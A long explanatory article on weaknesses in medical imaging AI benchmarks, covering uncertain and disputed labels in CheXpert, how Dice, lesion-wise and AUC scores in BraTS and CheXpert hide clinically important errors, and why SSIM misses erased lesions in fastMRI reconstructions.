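The uncertain labels are a bigger problem than one would expect from these scores, because there are so many of them. The training set has 12,730 studies with a positive label for consolidation and 23,976 with an uncertain one. Each team had to decide how to treat them. When Irvin and colleagues treated uncertain labels as positive, their model's AUC for atelectasis was 0.858, compared with 0.811 when they treated them as negative. For consolidation, treating them as negative worked better (0.932 against 0.899), though that gap could be due to chance. Radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the experts who later reviewed the images often decided that such cases were atelectasis.

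### What a report leaves out

Even a perfect labeller would only reproduce the report, which a radiologist writes to answer another doctor's question, not to list everything in the image. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured how much labels from reports differ from labels from images, using the 500 CheXpert test studies. A radiologist labelled each report's impression without seeing the X-ray, and the team compared those labels with an expert panel's labels for the images. Because a radiologist labelled the reports, the labeller's errors did not affect the comparison.

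The average F1 over eight labels was between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on how the team counted uncertain labels. F1 was highest for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, at 0.86, and was at most 0.46 for cardiomegaly. The report label was negative in 101 of the 151 studies where the panel saw an enlarged heart.

Many of those omissions are reasonable. A patient in intensive care may have repeated X-rays, and the radiologist has little reason to mention the enlarged heart again unless it has changed. In other cases, the radiologist mentioned it in the detailed findings but not in the impression.

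There were also studies where the report label was positive and the panel's was negative, 49 for oedema and 65 for pleural effusion. The radiologists who wrote these reports could often see earlier X-rays, so they would write that oedema had decreased or nearly resolved. The panel had a single examination and no medical history. In some of these cases the report may well be closer to the truth about the patient, so not every disagreement should count as an error in the report. Some disagreements arose because the person labelling reports was instructed to mark only the most specific condition, while the panel marked every condition it saw. This difference lowers the average F1.

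Some studies have found much better agreement. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, labels that a program extracted from reports matched the consensus of three radiologists for 97% of 1,344 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health collection. But these labels recorded only whether an X-ray was abnormal, which is much easier to determine than the specific abnormality. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner checked labels for individual findings in the same collection and found that they often did not match the images, according to Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*.

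*The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how large language models now extract accurate labels from reports without custom training for each task. These models should make fewer mistakes with negation than older software, but they can't identify an enlarged heart that the report doesn't mention.

Noisy training labels do less damage than one might expect. On four of the five competition findings, Irvin and colleagues' model agreed with the panel at least as well as the labels extracted from the test reports did, even when every uncertain report label was counted as correct. Random errors partly cancel out over 200,000 images, but systematic errors don't. For example, if intensive care reports regularly omit enlarged hearts, a model can learn to miss them in those patients.

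### How far the radiologists agreed

Errors in the test labels matter more, because they directly change the scores. For each finding, the eight radiologists who read CheXpert's test images chose between present, probably present, probably absent and absent. The organisers converted these answers to yes or no before taking the majority vote of five of the radiologists, so "probably present" counted the same as "present".

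Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, formed different panels of five from the same eight radiologists (56 such panels are possible) and checked how well their answers matched. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), a catalogue entry for the data, reports agreement above 90% for pneumothorax and support devices and low agreement for pneumonia and consolidation.

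The votes of the original five show how narrow some of the decisions were. These counts are calculated from figures in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and cover only the studies in which the majority said the finding was present:

| Finding | Positive studies | 3–2 vote | 4–1 vote | 5–0 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 261 | 29 | 74 | 158 |
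| Pneumothorax | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 35 | 37 | 32 |
| Oedema | 78 | 27 | 27 | 24 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 65 | 56 | 32 |
| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 72 | 73 | 6 |
| Consolidation | 29 | 22 | 6 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 11 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

Consolidation is one of the five findings that decided a model's rank, yet all five radiologists agreed on only one of the 29 studies marked positive for it. In 22 of them, the answer would have changed if one radiologist in the majority had voted the other way. Overall agreement rates can hide disagreement about positive studies. The five were unanimous about pneumonia in 394 of the 500 studies, but in 392 of those they agreed it was absent.

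Tubes and pacemakers are usually easy to see, but labelling pneumonia is partly a judgement about what caused a shadow. Irvin and colleagues call pneumonia a clinical diagnosis. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labelled 100 X-rays twice and agreed more on broad, descriptive labels than on specific, interpretive ones. Their agreement with their own earlier answers ranged from 0.26 to 1 (perfect agreement), depending on the label and the radiologist.

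### What a score near the human level means

A typical expert with a probability p of agreeing with the majority has an expected accuracy of p. Elangovan and colleagues use this to show how much a score depends on the cases. If p is 0.6, as in a 3–2 vote, the chance of getting at least 80 of 100 cases right is about 1 in 60,000, but if p is 0.9, it is 99%. The three comparison radiologists came close to this prediction, averaging 95% accuracy where the five reference radiologists were unanimous and 63% where they split 3–2.

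Guessing gives 50%, so experts do little better than chance on the split cases, and a weak model can look as good as a radiologist. Elangovan and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 on support devices. On the 3–2 cases it had an F1 of 0.75, slightly above the radiologists' 0.72, but on the unanimous cases it scored 0.76 and they scored 0.98. Gemini 3 is a general-purpose model that others have since surpassed, and the team asked it only a one-line question about each finding, so these results are weak evidence about the best current systems. But the weakness in the test would affect the evaluation of any model.

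Split votes can also make a model look better than radiologists. Suppose that on a borderline X-ray each radiologist independently has a 60% chance of saying "consolidation". A model that always says "consolidation" in such cases will match the majority of five radiologists 68% of the time, while a sixth radiologist, who has the same 60% chance of saying it, will match the majority only 54% of the time. The model scores higher without seeing anything the radiologist missed. Elangovan and colleagues' formula doesn't capture this, since it treats the majority answer as fixed, but they cite simulations in which models score above the agreement between human labellers.

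This may be part of the reason CheXpert models did so well against individual radiologists. Irvin and colleagues' first model beat all three radiologists on cardiomegaly, oedema and pleural effusion, but not their majority vote. A high CheXpert score is therefore good evidence that a model can predict what a panel would say, but weaker evidence that it reads X-rays better than a radiologist.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when scores fall below 80%. This would help with support devices, but it would leave only one unanimous positive study for consolidation, so organisers would first need a much larger test set.

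### BraTS outlines that start as a program's draft

Outlining a tumour by hand takes so long that BraTS annotators usually start from a computer's draft. Maleki, Amiruddin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation*, describe the five steps that the organisers of the metastasis task used for the scans from all but one of its sources:

1. Several versions of nnU-Net outlined each tumour, and the organisers merged the results. They kept enhancing tumour that only a minority of the versions had marked, so as not to lose small metastases.
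2. Medical students and neuroradiologists corrected the drafts. One of 52 neuroradiologists reviewed each student's work and returned incomplete cases.
3. A quality check removed stray voxels and any outside the brain.
4. A second neuroradiologist reviewed the outline.
5. A senior neuroradiologist made the final corrections and approved it.

Such checks miss some errors. In FeTS, a related challenge that tests programs at many hospitals, the organisers found major annotation errors in 125 of the 1,201 cases they checked. More than half of the metastasis cases did not go through the five steps. The University of California, San Diego, supplied 950 of the 1,778 cases, including 213 of the 303 in the standard test set, and one neuroradiologist annotated all of its scans.

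Having annotators correct nnU-Net drafts could favour entrants who use nnU-Net, as Kirscher's team did in 2026. Suppose a tumour fills 1,000 voxels, and the draft includes an extra rim of 100 that the annotators leave because it looks plausible. An entry that includes the same rim gets a Dice score of 1, while one that outlines the tumour exactly gets 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,100), or 0.95. The annotators may well correct most of these rims, but we can't tell from the final outlines how many they left, because nobody outlined the same cases without a draft.

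The 2025 metastasis task was designed to fill this gap. Two neuroradiologists each outlined 75 additional test cases four times. According to *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted clinical neuroradiology* (2025), each annotator drew the outline from scratch twice and then corrected an nnU-Net draft twice, with seven days between stages so that they would remember less of the images. Comparing these outlines shows how consistent each annotator is and how far experts differ.

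The organisers could use the same data to test for bias towards nnU-Net. If switching from the hand-drawn outlines to the corrected drafts raises the scores of nnU-Net-based entries more than those of other entries, the drafts are probably the reason. But the annotators always drew from scratch first, so practice could explain some of the difference between the two kinds of outline. Maleki and colleagues describe the design but report no agreement figures or comparison of entries.

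### Why agreement is not proof

Adding annotators makes a reference standard more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared single readers, majority votes and panel discussions on 1,100 chest X-rays to find which gave the most reproducible labels. In a discussion, unlike a vote, one radiologist can point out something the others overlooked. But if every radiologist misses a tumour hidden behind the heart, both methods give "no tumour", and a model that detects it is marked wrong even though a CT scan could show that it was right.

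The outer region of a brain tumour in BraTS includes both swelling and tissue that tumour cells have invaded, and the two can look the same on MRI. Experts could therefore draw identical outlines without knowing which part contains tumour. A biopsy can show this, but only at the spots the surgeon samples. After radiotherapy, the bright area around a metastasis can grow for a while even though the tumour hasn't, and Maleki and colleagues note that experienced specialists struggle to tell this from tumour growth using images alone. Doctors often have to wait for later scans to find out which it is.

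Organisers could use these stronger references for some cases, but they would have to choose the cases carefully. Doctors order a CT scan or biopsy when they are worried or unsure, so a test set of only patients who had one would contain a higher proportion of serious and puzzling cases than a hospital normally sees.

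## What overlap and accuracy scores leave out

The third condition is that the metric tracks something that matters to the patient. BraTS relies heavily on the Dice score, and CheXpert ranked its models by AUC. (SSIM, which fastMRI uses, fails in other ways because it scores whole images.) Each of these scores reduces many judgements to one number, and simple arithmetic shows much of what is lost.

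### Missed lesions and small tumours

Suppose a patient has a brain tumour of 20 ml and a separate one of 0.2 ml. A program outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one. The reference outline contains 20.2 ml, the program's outline contains 20 ml, and the two share 20 ml:

Dice = 2 × 20 / (20.2 + 20) = 0.995

A program that finds both tumours but draws the large one 2% too small gets an overlap score of 0.990, which is lower than the score for missing the small tumour entirely. Yet the small tumour, at 0.2 ml, is about 7 mm across, and a patient with metastases may need treatment for each tumour.

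Dice counts voxels, so a lesion matters only in proportion to its volume. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the ways a metric can fail to fit its problem. Doctors monitoring a cancer need to know whether the number of lesions has grown, and Dice does not measure that. The program described in *Automated detection and quantification of brain metastases on clinical MRI data* had a Dice score of 0.90 per patient but only 0.72 per metastasis.

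The same error also lowers the score more when the tumour is small. If a program draws a round tumour 1 mm too large on every side, which is one voxel in BraTS, it scores 0.91 on a 20 ml tumour, 0.65 on a 0.2 ml tumour and 0.40 on a 0.02 ml tumour. A low average may therefore mean that the outlines are poor, or just that many patients have small tumours.

Sørensen, Carlsen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the HD-GLIO Deep Learning Algorithm for Brain Tumour Segmentation*, saw the effect of size in routine follow-up care. HD-GLIO is a free program, built on nnU-Net, that outlines gliomas before and after surgery. The team ran it on scans from 60 consecutive patients in Copenhagen and compared its outlines with ones that radiologists had agreed on. HD-GLIO or the radiologists marked enhancing tumour in 31 patients:

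| Patients with enhancing tumour | Number | Median Dice |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 ml | 13 | 0.86 |
| Less than 1 ml | 18 | 0.00 |
| All | 31 | 0.40 |

The median for the 18 patients with small tumours is zero because either HD-GLIO or the radiologists marked nothing in 12 of them. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (Slachta, Halaj and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 tools, gives 0.40 as the score for tumours under 1 ml, but 0.40 is the score for all 31 patients.

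HD-GLIO's developers had reported medians of 0.89 to 0.91. In the larger of their two test sets, every patient had a tumour that had started growing again, whereas most of the Copenhagen patients had little or no enhancing tumour. Some disagreements were due to the radiologists' errors. In one patient they had mistaken two blood vessels for tumour, and in another they had overlooked a small tumour that HD-GLIO found.

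Dice can also make a program look worse than it is. HD-GLIO's tumour volumes agreed almost perfectly with the radiologists' (a concordance of 0.997 out of 1), because the 12 disputed patients together had only about 1% of all the enhancing tumour. That agreement might be enough for a doctor who only needs the total volume. But one patient had 44% of all the enhancing tumour, so the concordance mostly reflects large tumours and is weak evidence about small ones.

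The score also doesn't show whether an outline is too small or too large. An outline 20% smaller than the tumour scores 0.89, and one 20% larger scores 0.91. Few doctors would consider these errors nearly equivalent, because in radiotherapy an outline that is too small can leave tumour untreated, while one that is too large can expose healthy brain to radiation.

### Measuring whether a tumour has grown

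Glioma trials usually judge treatments by the RANO (Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology) criteria. The current version, *RANO 2.0* (Wen, van den Bent and colleagues, 2023), defines progression as a tumour volume at least 40% above its smallest earlier measurement, and partial response as a fall in volume of at least 65% from the baseline scan that lasts four weeks.

The volume thresholds were chosen to match the older thresholds for area, a rise of 25% or a fall of 50%. If a tumour keeps its shape, its volume is proportional to its area to the power of 1.5, so a 25% rise in area corresponds to a rise of about 40% in volume, and a 50% fall in area to a fall of about 65%.

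Suppose a tumour grows from 10 to 13 ml. This 30% rise counts as stable disease. If a program outlines the tumour 5% too small on the first scan and 5% too large on the second, the measured volumes are 9.5 and 13.65 ml, a rise of 44%, which counts as progressive disease. If the errors are all at the tumour's edge, the two outlines still have Dice scores of 0.97 and 0.98.

Somewhat larger errors can make an unchanged tumour appear to progress. If a program measures a 10 ml tumour as 8.3 ml on one scan and 11.7 ml on a later one, the tumour appears to have grown by 41%. The Dice scores would be 0.91 and 0.92, both higher than HD-GLIO's median for tumours over 1 ml.

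A program with a lower Dice score can still measure growth correctly if its percentage error is constant, because the error cancels out when one volume is divided by the other. A program that always draws tumours 15% too small scores 0.92 on both scans in the first example and measures 8.5 and 11.05 ml, a rise of exactly 30%.

Slachta and colleagues also argue that consistency between scans can matter more than a high Dice score on one. Random errors make a false finding of progression more likely, because RANO compares each scan with the smallest earlier measurement, which is likely to be one where the program drew the tumour too small. Slachta and colleagues' view that random errors do limited harm because they average out over a series of scans therefore seems doubtful. Their worry about systematic errors is better founded when the error changes from scan to scan, for example if a program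 labels blood left by surgery as tumour on one scan and the blood has gone by the next.

Their review is also unreliable on the thresholds. It defines progression as a 50% rise in enhancing volume and describes volume as the primary endpoint. Wen and colleagues set the threshold at 40% and keep two-dimensional measurement as the primary method, with volume as an option. Sakata, Fushimi and colleagues (2025), in a radiology review also titled *RANO 2.0*, give the same 40%. With a 50% threshold, the measured 44% rise would have counted as stable disease.

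A wrong tumor volume doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, because doctors also consider the patient's condition and steroid dose. In the first 12 weeks after radiotherapy, treatment effects look like tumor growth in up to 30–40% of glioblastoma patients, so a patient who is otherwise stable needs a second scan to confirm progression. After 12 weeks, a second scan is usually optional, and wrongly concluding that the tumor has progressed could end a patient's treatment in a trial.

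Doctors' own measurements have errors too, and Sørensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which HD-GLIO's volumes tracked survival better than the standard RANO assessment did. *Volumetric MRI-based response assessment and prognostic value in newly diagnosed glioblastoma* applied three versions of the RANO criteria to the same 137 patients, and the median time to progression or death was 7.9, 9.7 or 11.3 months depending on the version.

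Few developers have published evidence of how well their programs measure change, which a trial would need. Slachta and colleagues list a figure for repeatability over time for only one of their 13 tools, AutoRANO. Its developers tested it on 713 follow-up scans of 54 glioblastoma patients, and its measurements of volume change had an agreement of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

### Patients with no enhancing tumour

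Some gliomas have no enhancing tumour. This was true of almost 40% of the low-grade patients in the training set, according to *MRI brain tumor segmentation and uncertainty estimation using 3D-UNet architectures* (2020). In such cases, the BraTS organisers give a program a Dice score of 1 if it marks no enhancing tumour and 0 if it marks even one voxel.

*nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Isensee, Jäger and colleagues, 2020) explains how patients without enhancing tumour affected the 2020 BraTS ranking. The organisers ranked the entries on each patient separately, using both Dice and HD95. HD95 measures how far apart two outlines are. About 95% of the points on each outline lie within that distance of the other. For a patient without enhancing tumour, a program got a perfect HD95 of 0 if it marked none and 373.13 if it marked any, the distance in millimetres between opposite corners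 of a BraTS image. Every entry therefore came joint first or joint last on such a patient.

Networks tend to make this mistake because small blood vessels near a tumour also light up with contrast agent. In *No New-Net*, Isensee, Kickingereder and colleagues (2018) relabelled all enhancing voxels as necrosis (dead tissue) if their program marked fewer in total than a set threshold. Necrosis is part of the tumour core, so the scores for the core and the whole tumour did not change. They chose the threshold with the best average Dice on the training cases, and the average for enhancing tumour rose from 0.759 to 0.787. Their entry came second out of 64 teams.

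Other teams did the same. *3D Semantic Segmentation of Brain Tumor for Overall Survival Prediction* (2020) used a threshold of 300 voxels, which, together with another clean-up step, raised the training score from 0.757 to 0.782. *Multi-Decoder Networks with Multi-Denoising Inputs for Tumor Segmentation* (2020) relabelled any connected region under 500 voxels. The nnU-Net team won in 2020 with a version of the method, and *Multimodal CNN Networks for Brain Tumor Segmentation in MRI* (2022) and *Unified HT-CNNs Architecture* (2024) describe later entries that used it. But the team behind the 2020 3D-UNet entry found no threshold that improved its results, because relabelling helped some patients and hurt others.

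Relabelling usually raises the average Dice score. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 10 have no enhancing tumour, and a program marks a few stray voxels in 8 of those 10. Another 5 patients have a small enhancing tumour, which the program outlines with a Dice score of 0.6. Relabelling every small region changes the eight scores of 0 to 1 and the five scores of 0.6 to 0. The total rises by 8 and falls by 3, so the average over the 100 patients goes up by 0.05, even though the program's output no longer includes the tumours it had found in five patients.

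This seems to have happened to the 2020 winners. One of their validation cases scored 0 for enhancing tumour, although the network had outlined the tumour in its output before the relabelling. Isensee and colleagues recommend leaving out the relabelling in clinical settings where small enhancing tumours could be critical.

Whether relabelling helps patients depends on how the doctor uses the outlines. Before surgery on a large glioma, removing a few stray voxels on a blood vessel probably does more good than harm, since the surgeon will study the scan anyway. But at follow-up, a small new spot may be the earliest sign that the tumour is back. Under Wen and colleagues' RANO criteria, new enhancement in a tumour that had none can count as progression. A threshold of 500 voxels would erase a round tumour almost 10 mm across, which is about the minimum size for a measurable lesion under RANO.

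The teams were responding sensibly to the rule. Organisers could remove the incentive by separately reporting how often a program correctly decides whether there is any enhancing tumour and how well it outlines the tumour in patients who have one.

### Scoring each lesion separately

In 2023 the BraTS organisers began to score lesions one by one. *Analysis of the BraTS 2023 Intracranial Meningioma Segmentation Challenge* (2024) describes how this works for meningiomas:

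1. The scoring software expands the reference outlines by one voxel and treats any that now touch as a single lesion. This keeps a fragment beside a tumour from counting as a second tumour.
2. It calculates Dice and HD95 for each lesion.
3. It gives every missed lesion a Dice score of 0 and an HD95 of 374, and does the same for every lesion that the program marked where there is none.
4. It averages the results over all these lesions, real and invented.

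In the example with tumours of 20 ml and 0.2 ml, averaging the Dice score over individual lesions lowers it from 0.995 to 0.5. This fixes the most serious fault of the old score. *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS-METS) Challenge 2023* (2023) explains that the organisers of the metastasis task introduced the method to avoid favouring models that only capture large lesions.

Lesion-wise scores depend on settings that differ between tasks, so they are comparable only if those settings match. The meningioma organisers ignored reference lesions under 50 voxels, in case these were annotation errors, but the metastasis organisers ignored only those under 2 voxels. A lesion of 40 voxels, about 4 mm across, therefore counts only in the metastasis task. *Automated Detection of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions on 7-tesla MRI* (2026), which borrows the BraTS method, sets the minimum at 5 voxels and expands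 the outlines by two voxels.

The new score also keeps some of the old incentive to delete small regions. Suppose a program has outlined a patient's main tumour perfectly and has also marked a small spot. The spot has a probability p of being a second tumour, and if it is one, the program's outline of it has a Dice score of d. The patient's score is then one of four values:

| | Spot is a tumour | Spot is not a tumour |
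|---|---|---|
| Program keeps the spot | (1 + d) / 2 | 1/2 |
| Program deletes the spot | 1/2 | 1 |

The expected score is 1/2 + pd/2 for keeping the spot and 1 − p/2 for deleting it, so keeping it scores higher on average only if p is greater than 1 / (1 + d). If d is 0.6, a team that wants to win should delete every spot with less than a 62.5% chance of being a tumour, but a doctor looking for metastases would probably want to see a spot with a 20% chance.

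Lesion-wise scoring also gives every lesion equal weight, whatever its size or position. Missing a 0.2 ml tumour lowers the score as much as missing a 20 ml one, and a tumour pressing on the brainstem counts no more than one in a less dangerous place.

### What the AUC leaves out in CheXpert

The AUC depends only on the order a model ranks patients in. *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI* (Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, 2025) points out that it combines all possible thresholds and does not reflect performance at any particular one. But a hospital has to choose a threshold if it wants the software to flag patients.

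Two models with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold a hospital needs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose model A scores 60% of diseased patients above every healthy patient and mixes the other 40% at random among the healthy. Model B scores 60% of healthy patients below every diseased patient and mixes the other 40% at random among the diseased. With either model, the diseased patient always scores higher in 60% of pairs and does so half the time in the rest, so both AUCs are 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If the hospital wants to catch 95% of cases, model A wrongly flags 88% of healthy patients and model B flags 38%. If it wants almost no false alarms, model A finds 60% of cases and model B finds hardly any.

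The same problem affects CheXpert's comparison with radiologists. Developers did not have to say before the test which threshold their model would use, whereas a hospital would have to set one in advance, using data from other patients.

The best threshold for a model depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, but its AUC is the same whichever threshold a hospital picks. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 at one threshold misses 2 of them and raises 98 false alarms. If a higher threshold changes its sensitivity to 0.80 and its specificity to 0.97, it misses 4 and raises 29 false alarms. The lower threshold is better only if missing a case is more than about 34 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true of a large pneumothorax, which can kill quickly, but probably not of a slightly enlarged heart.

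It also leaves out prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients when sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. The two middle rows use the shares of positive studies in CheXpert's test set.

| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20.8% (pleural effusion) | 187 | 79 | 70% |
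| 5.8% (consolidation) | 52 | 94 | 36% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The last column is the positive predictive value. At 2% prevalence, a doctor who follows up every alarm will find no disease five times out of six, even though the model is as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones as it was at 50%. The model could still help rule out disease, since only 2 of the 884 patients it doesn't flag have it.

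For rare findings, Kocak and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. In their example, where 5% of patients have the disease, a model with a ROC AUC of 0.95 scores 0.58 on this measure, compared with 0.05 for guessing. Because the measure changes with prevalence, it is a poor way to compare results from hospitals where prevalence differs.

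Finally, a model can have a high AUC even when its probabilities are far too high or too low. In the earlier example of five patients, the AUC was 0.83 and the highest score was 0.9. Dividing all five scores by 100 leaves their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the highest predicted probability of disease falls from 90% to 0.9%. In a calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% probability of disease have it. Doctors need calibration to use the probability itself, for instance to decide whether a CT scan is worthwhile.

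Calibration is a problem in segmentation too. Isensee and colleagues noted in 2018 that training a network to maximise Dice produces badly calibrated probabilities, nearly all close to 0 or 1. To address this, BraTS ran a separate task in 2019 and 2020 that rewarded programs for reporting high confidence where their segmentations were right and low confidence where they were wrong.

### Matching the metric to the clinical question

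Competition organisers often choose metrics out of habit. Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022 to justify their metrics. In 24% of the competitions, the organisers had relied on common practice. In three, they had unknowingly used two versions of the same metric in one ranking.

Their catalogue of errors comes from 62 experts, who worked through several rounds of surveys and identified 37 separate sources of trouble. A companion framework called *Metrics Reloaded* recommends metrics for particular problems, so that organisers start from the clinical question instead of from a popular score. The catalogue sorts the errors into three groups, which correspond to three decisions:

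1. What kind of answer does the doctor need? It could be one label for the whole image, a map of which voxels are diseased, the location of each lesion, or a separate outline of each lesion.
2. Which properties of the problem could mislead a metric? Organisers should consider whether edges or volumes matter more, whether some mistakes are worse than others, how small the lesions are, how common the disease is, and whether some patients have nothing to find.
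3. How should the scores be calculated, combined and reported? An average over all voxels in a dataset, for example, can hide failures in patients with small tumours.

For brain metastases, a doctor needs to know how many there are and where they are. Suitable measures would be the share of metastases found, the number of false alarms per patient, and the Dice score for the metastases found. BraTS's lesion-wise Dice combines all three, so a program that misses some metastases can get the same score as one that finds them all but outlines them badly.

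For a glioma under treatment, the main measure should be the error in the change in tumor size between scans, along with how often that error leads to the wrong RANO category. Software that flags urgent chest X-rays needs a threshold chosen in advance, and its developers should report sensitivity and positive predictive value at the prevalence of urgent findings in the hospital that will use it.

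Single scores probably persist because a challenge has to produce a winner. Organisers could keep the ranking and also publish each entry's results for every patient and lesion. A hospital could then calculate the figures it needs, such as how often a program misses tumours under 1 ml.

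## Why image similarity scores miss errors in reconstructed MRI

For fastMRI, the third condition depends mainly on SSIM, a measure of similarity to the complete scan, because radiologists saw only the entries with the highest SSIM. A reconstruction can score very well and still omit the small tear that explains a patient's pain, or show a blood vessel that the patient doesn't have.

### Many images fit the same measurements

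A shortened scan leaves some lines of k-space unmeasured, and many different images fit the lines that remain. For example, the Fourier transform of a row of four pixels comes down to four numbers: the total, the difference between the first and third pixels, the difference between the second and fourth, and the total of the odd-numbered pixels minus the total of the even-numbered ones. The last number carries the finest detail. If the scanner skips it, the rows (10, 20, 10, 20), (15, 15, 15, 15) and (20, 10, 20, 10) all give the same measurements, a total of 60 and two differences of 0. If the first row is the true one, the second has an SSIM near 0 and the third has a negative SSIM.

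Something other than the measurements therefore has to settle the choice. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, describe the standard approach as a search for the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

Here y is the set of measurements, and Ax is what the scanner would measure if the patient looked like x, so the first term is the mismatch with the data. R(x) is large when x looks unlike a real scan, and λ sets how much R(x) counts. In compressed sensing, people write R by hand, for instance to favour compressible images. A neural network instead learns from complete scans what images usually look like. If 95 of 100 training patches that fit the measurements were flat and 5 were striped, a network does well on average by producing something close to flat, but it gets the 5 striped patches wrong.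 Most disease is rarer than normal anatomy, so this kind of guess will tend to favour normal anatomy.

Many networks repeatedly compare their image with the measured lines and correct any mismatch, which rules out images that contradict the data. But *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check can't detect errors in the unmeasured part, where erasing a lesion or inventing a vessel leaves the mismatch unchanged. In the four-pixel example, the mismatch is zero for all three rows.

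Real scanners do better than this example because they have several receiver coils. The knee scans in the 2019 fastMRI challenge came from 15 coils, so even at eightfold acceleration there were more measurements than unknowns. But the coils' signals overlap a lot, and Knoll and colleagues explain that a program still needs prior knowledge to get a good image. The extra coils clearly helped, since entries averaged an SSIM of 0.895 at eightfold acceleration with all the coils, but only 0.707 at fourfold with the artificial single coil.

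Better networks can reduce false details but not eliminate them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) proves that any method whose answers fit the measurements and vary little will add small false details to some images. It also proves that if a method's images are realistic and fit the measurements, no false detail can be larger than the biggest difference between two realistic images that fit those same measurements. These results don't establish whether the unavoidable details are large enough to matter to a doctor, which depends on how much of the scan is missing.

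### What the average hides

SSIM compares a patch x of the reference image with the same patch y of the reconstruction. Beauferris, Teuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction Challenge*, give the usual formula:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

The two μ terms are the average brightness of each patch, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances (how widely the brightness varies), and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places in both patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The first brackets in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second brackets compare contrast and structure together. For the patches 10, 20, 10, 20 and 12, 22, 12, 22, ignoring the constants, the brightness part is 510/514, or 0.992, and the contrast and structure part is 1.

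Averaging hides errors that sharply lower the score of a single patch. If a program smooths away a lesion, the covariance in that patch collapses and so does its score, but the image's score is the mean over all patches. The fastMRI organisers used the default settings of a common software package, which slides a window of 7 × 7 pixels over the image. A knee image of 320 × 320 pixels has 98,596 such windows, and a lesion 6 pixels wide, or about 3 mm, touches 144 of them. Even if erasing the lesion lowered all 144 scores from 1 to 0, the image's score would drop by only 0.0015. A knee scan has about 36 images, so if the lesion appears on two of them, the score for the whole scan drops by 0.00008. The four finalists in the main fourfold track in 2019 scored between 0.927 and 0.928, so erasing a lesion like this from every patient would lower an entry's score by less than a tenth of that range.

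Mai and colleagues did a similar calculation for PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), another common score that depends on the average squared error. They imagined a program that erases a 5.8 mm wide stroke from a brain scan, and assumed that the squared error is 100 times as large inside the stroke as elsewhere. The erasure would lower PSNR by about 0.03 decibels, whereas the same four knee finalists were 0.2 decibels apart. Both calculations show that a score can miss an erased lesion, but they don't measure how often programs erase one.

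Real reconstructions also provide some evidence. Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction* (Noordman, Yakar and colleagues, 2023), found no significant difference in SSIM between images with and without lesions for several reconstruction methods. *Hardware Acceleration in Portable MRIs* (2025), however, calls a score above 0.9 excellent and recommends SSIM for diagnostic imaging because it responds to changes in structures such as lesions. SSIM does respond to these changes when it is calculated for a patch, but not when it is averaged over an image.

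SSIM can also fall sharply because of differences that don't matter clinically. In 2020 a team called HungryGrads set the empty air around the head to almost exactly zero. The reference images have faint noise there, so the team's SSIM fell by about 0.3, thousands of times the loss from the erased knee lesion. Muckley and colleagues later recalculated the scores without the background. HungryGrads would still have missed the final, but another team would have reached it in one track. In 2019 one participant had trained a separate model to put the noise back.

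A program can even lose points for improving on the complete scan, which has noise and sometimes motion blur. *Towards Modality- and Sampling-Universal Learning Strategies for Accelerating Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) describes a 2024 heart MRI challenge in which SSIM fell as radiologists rated reconstructions above the reference images.

### The 2019 knee results

In 2019 the seven radiologists who chose the winners compared the four finalists in each track on five randomly chosen cases.

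In the eightfold track, five of the seven radiologists ranked the entry from Philips and Leiden University Medical Center first, and the other two ranked it second. It also had the highest SSIM. In the single-coil track, the radiologists' favourite again had the highest SSIM, but root-mean-square error, a simpler measure, put the finalists in almost the reverse order.

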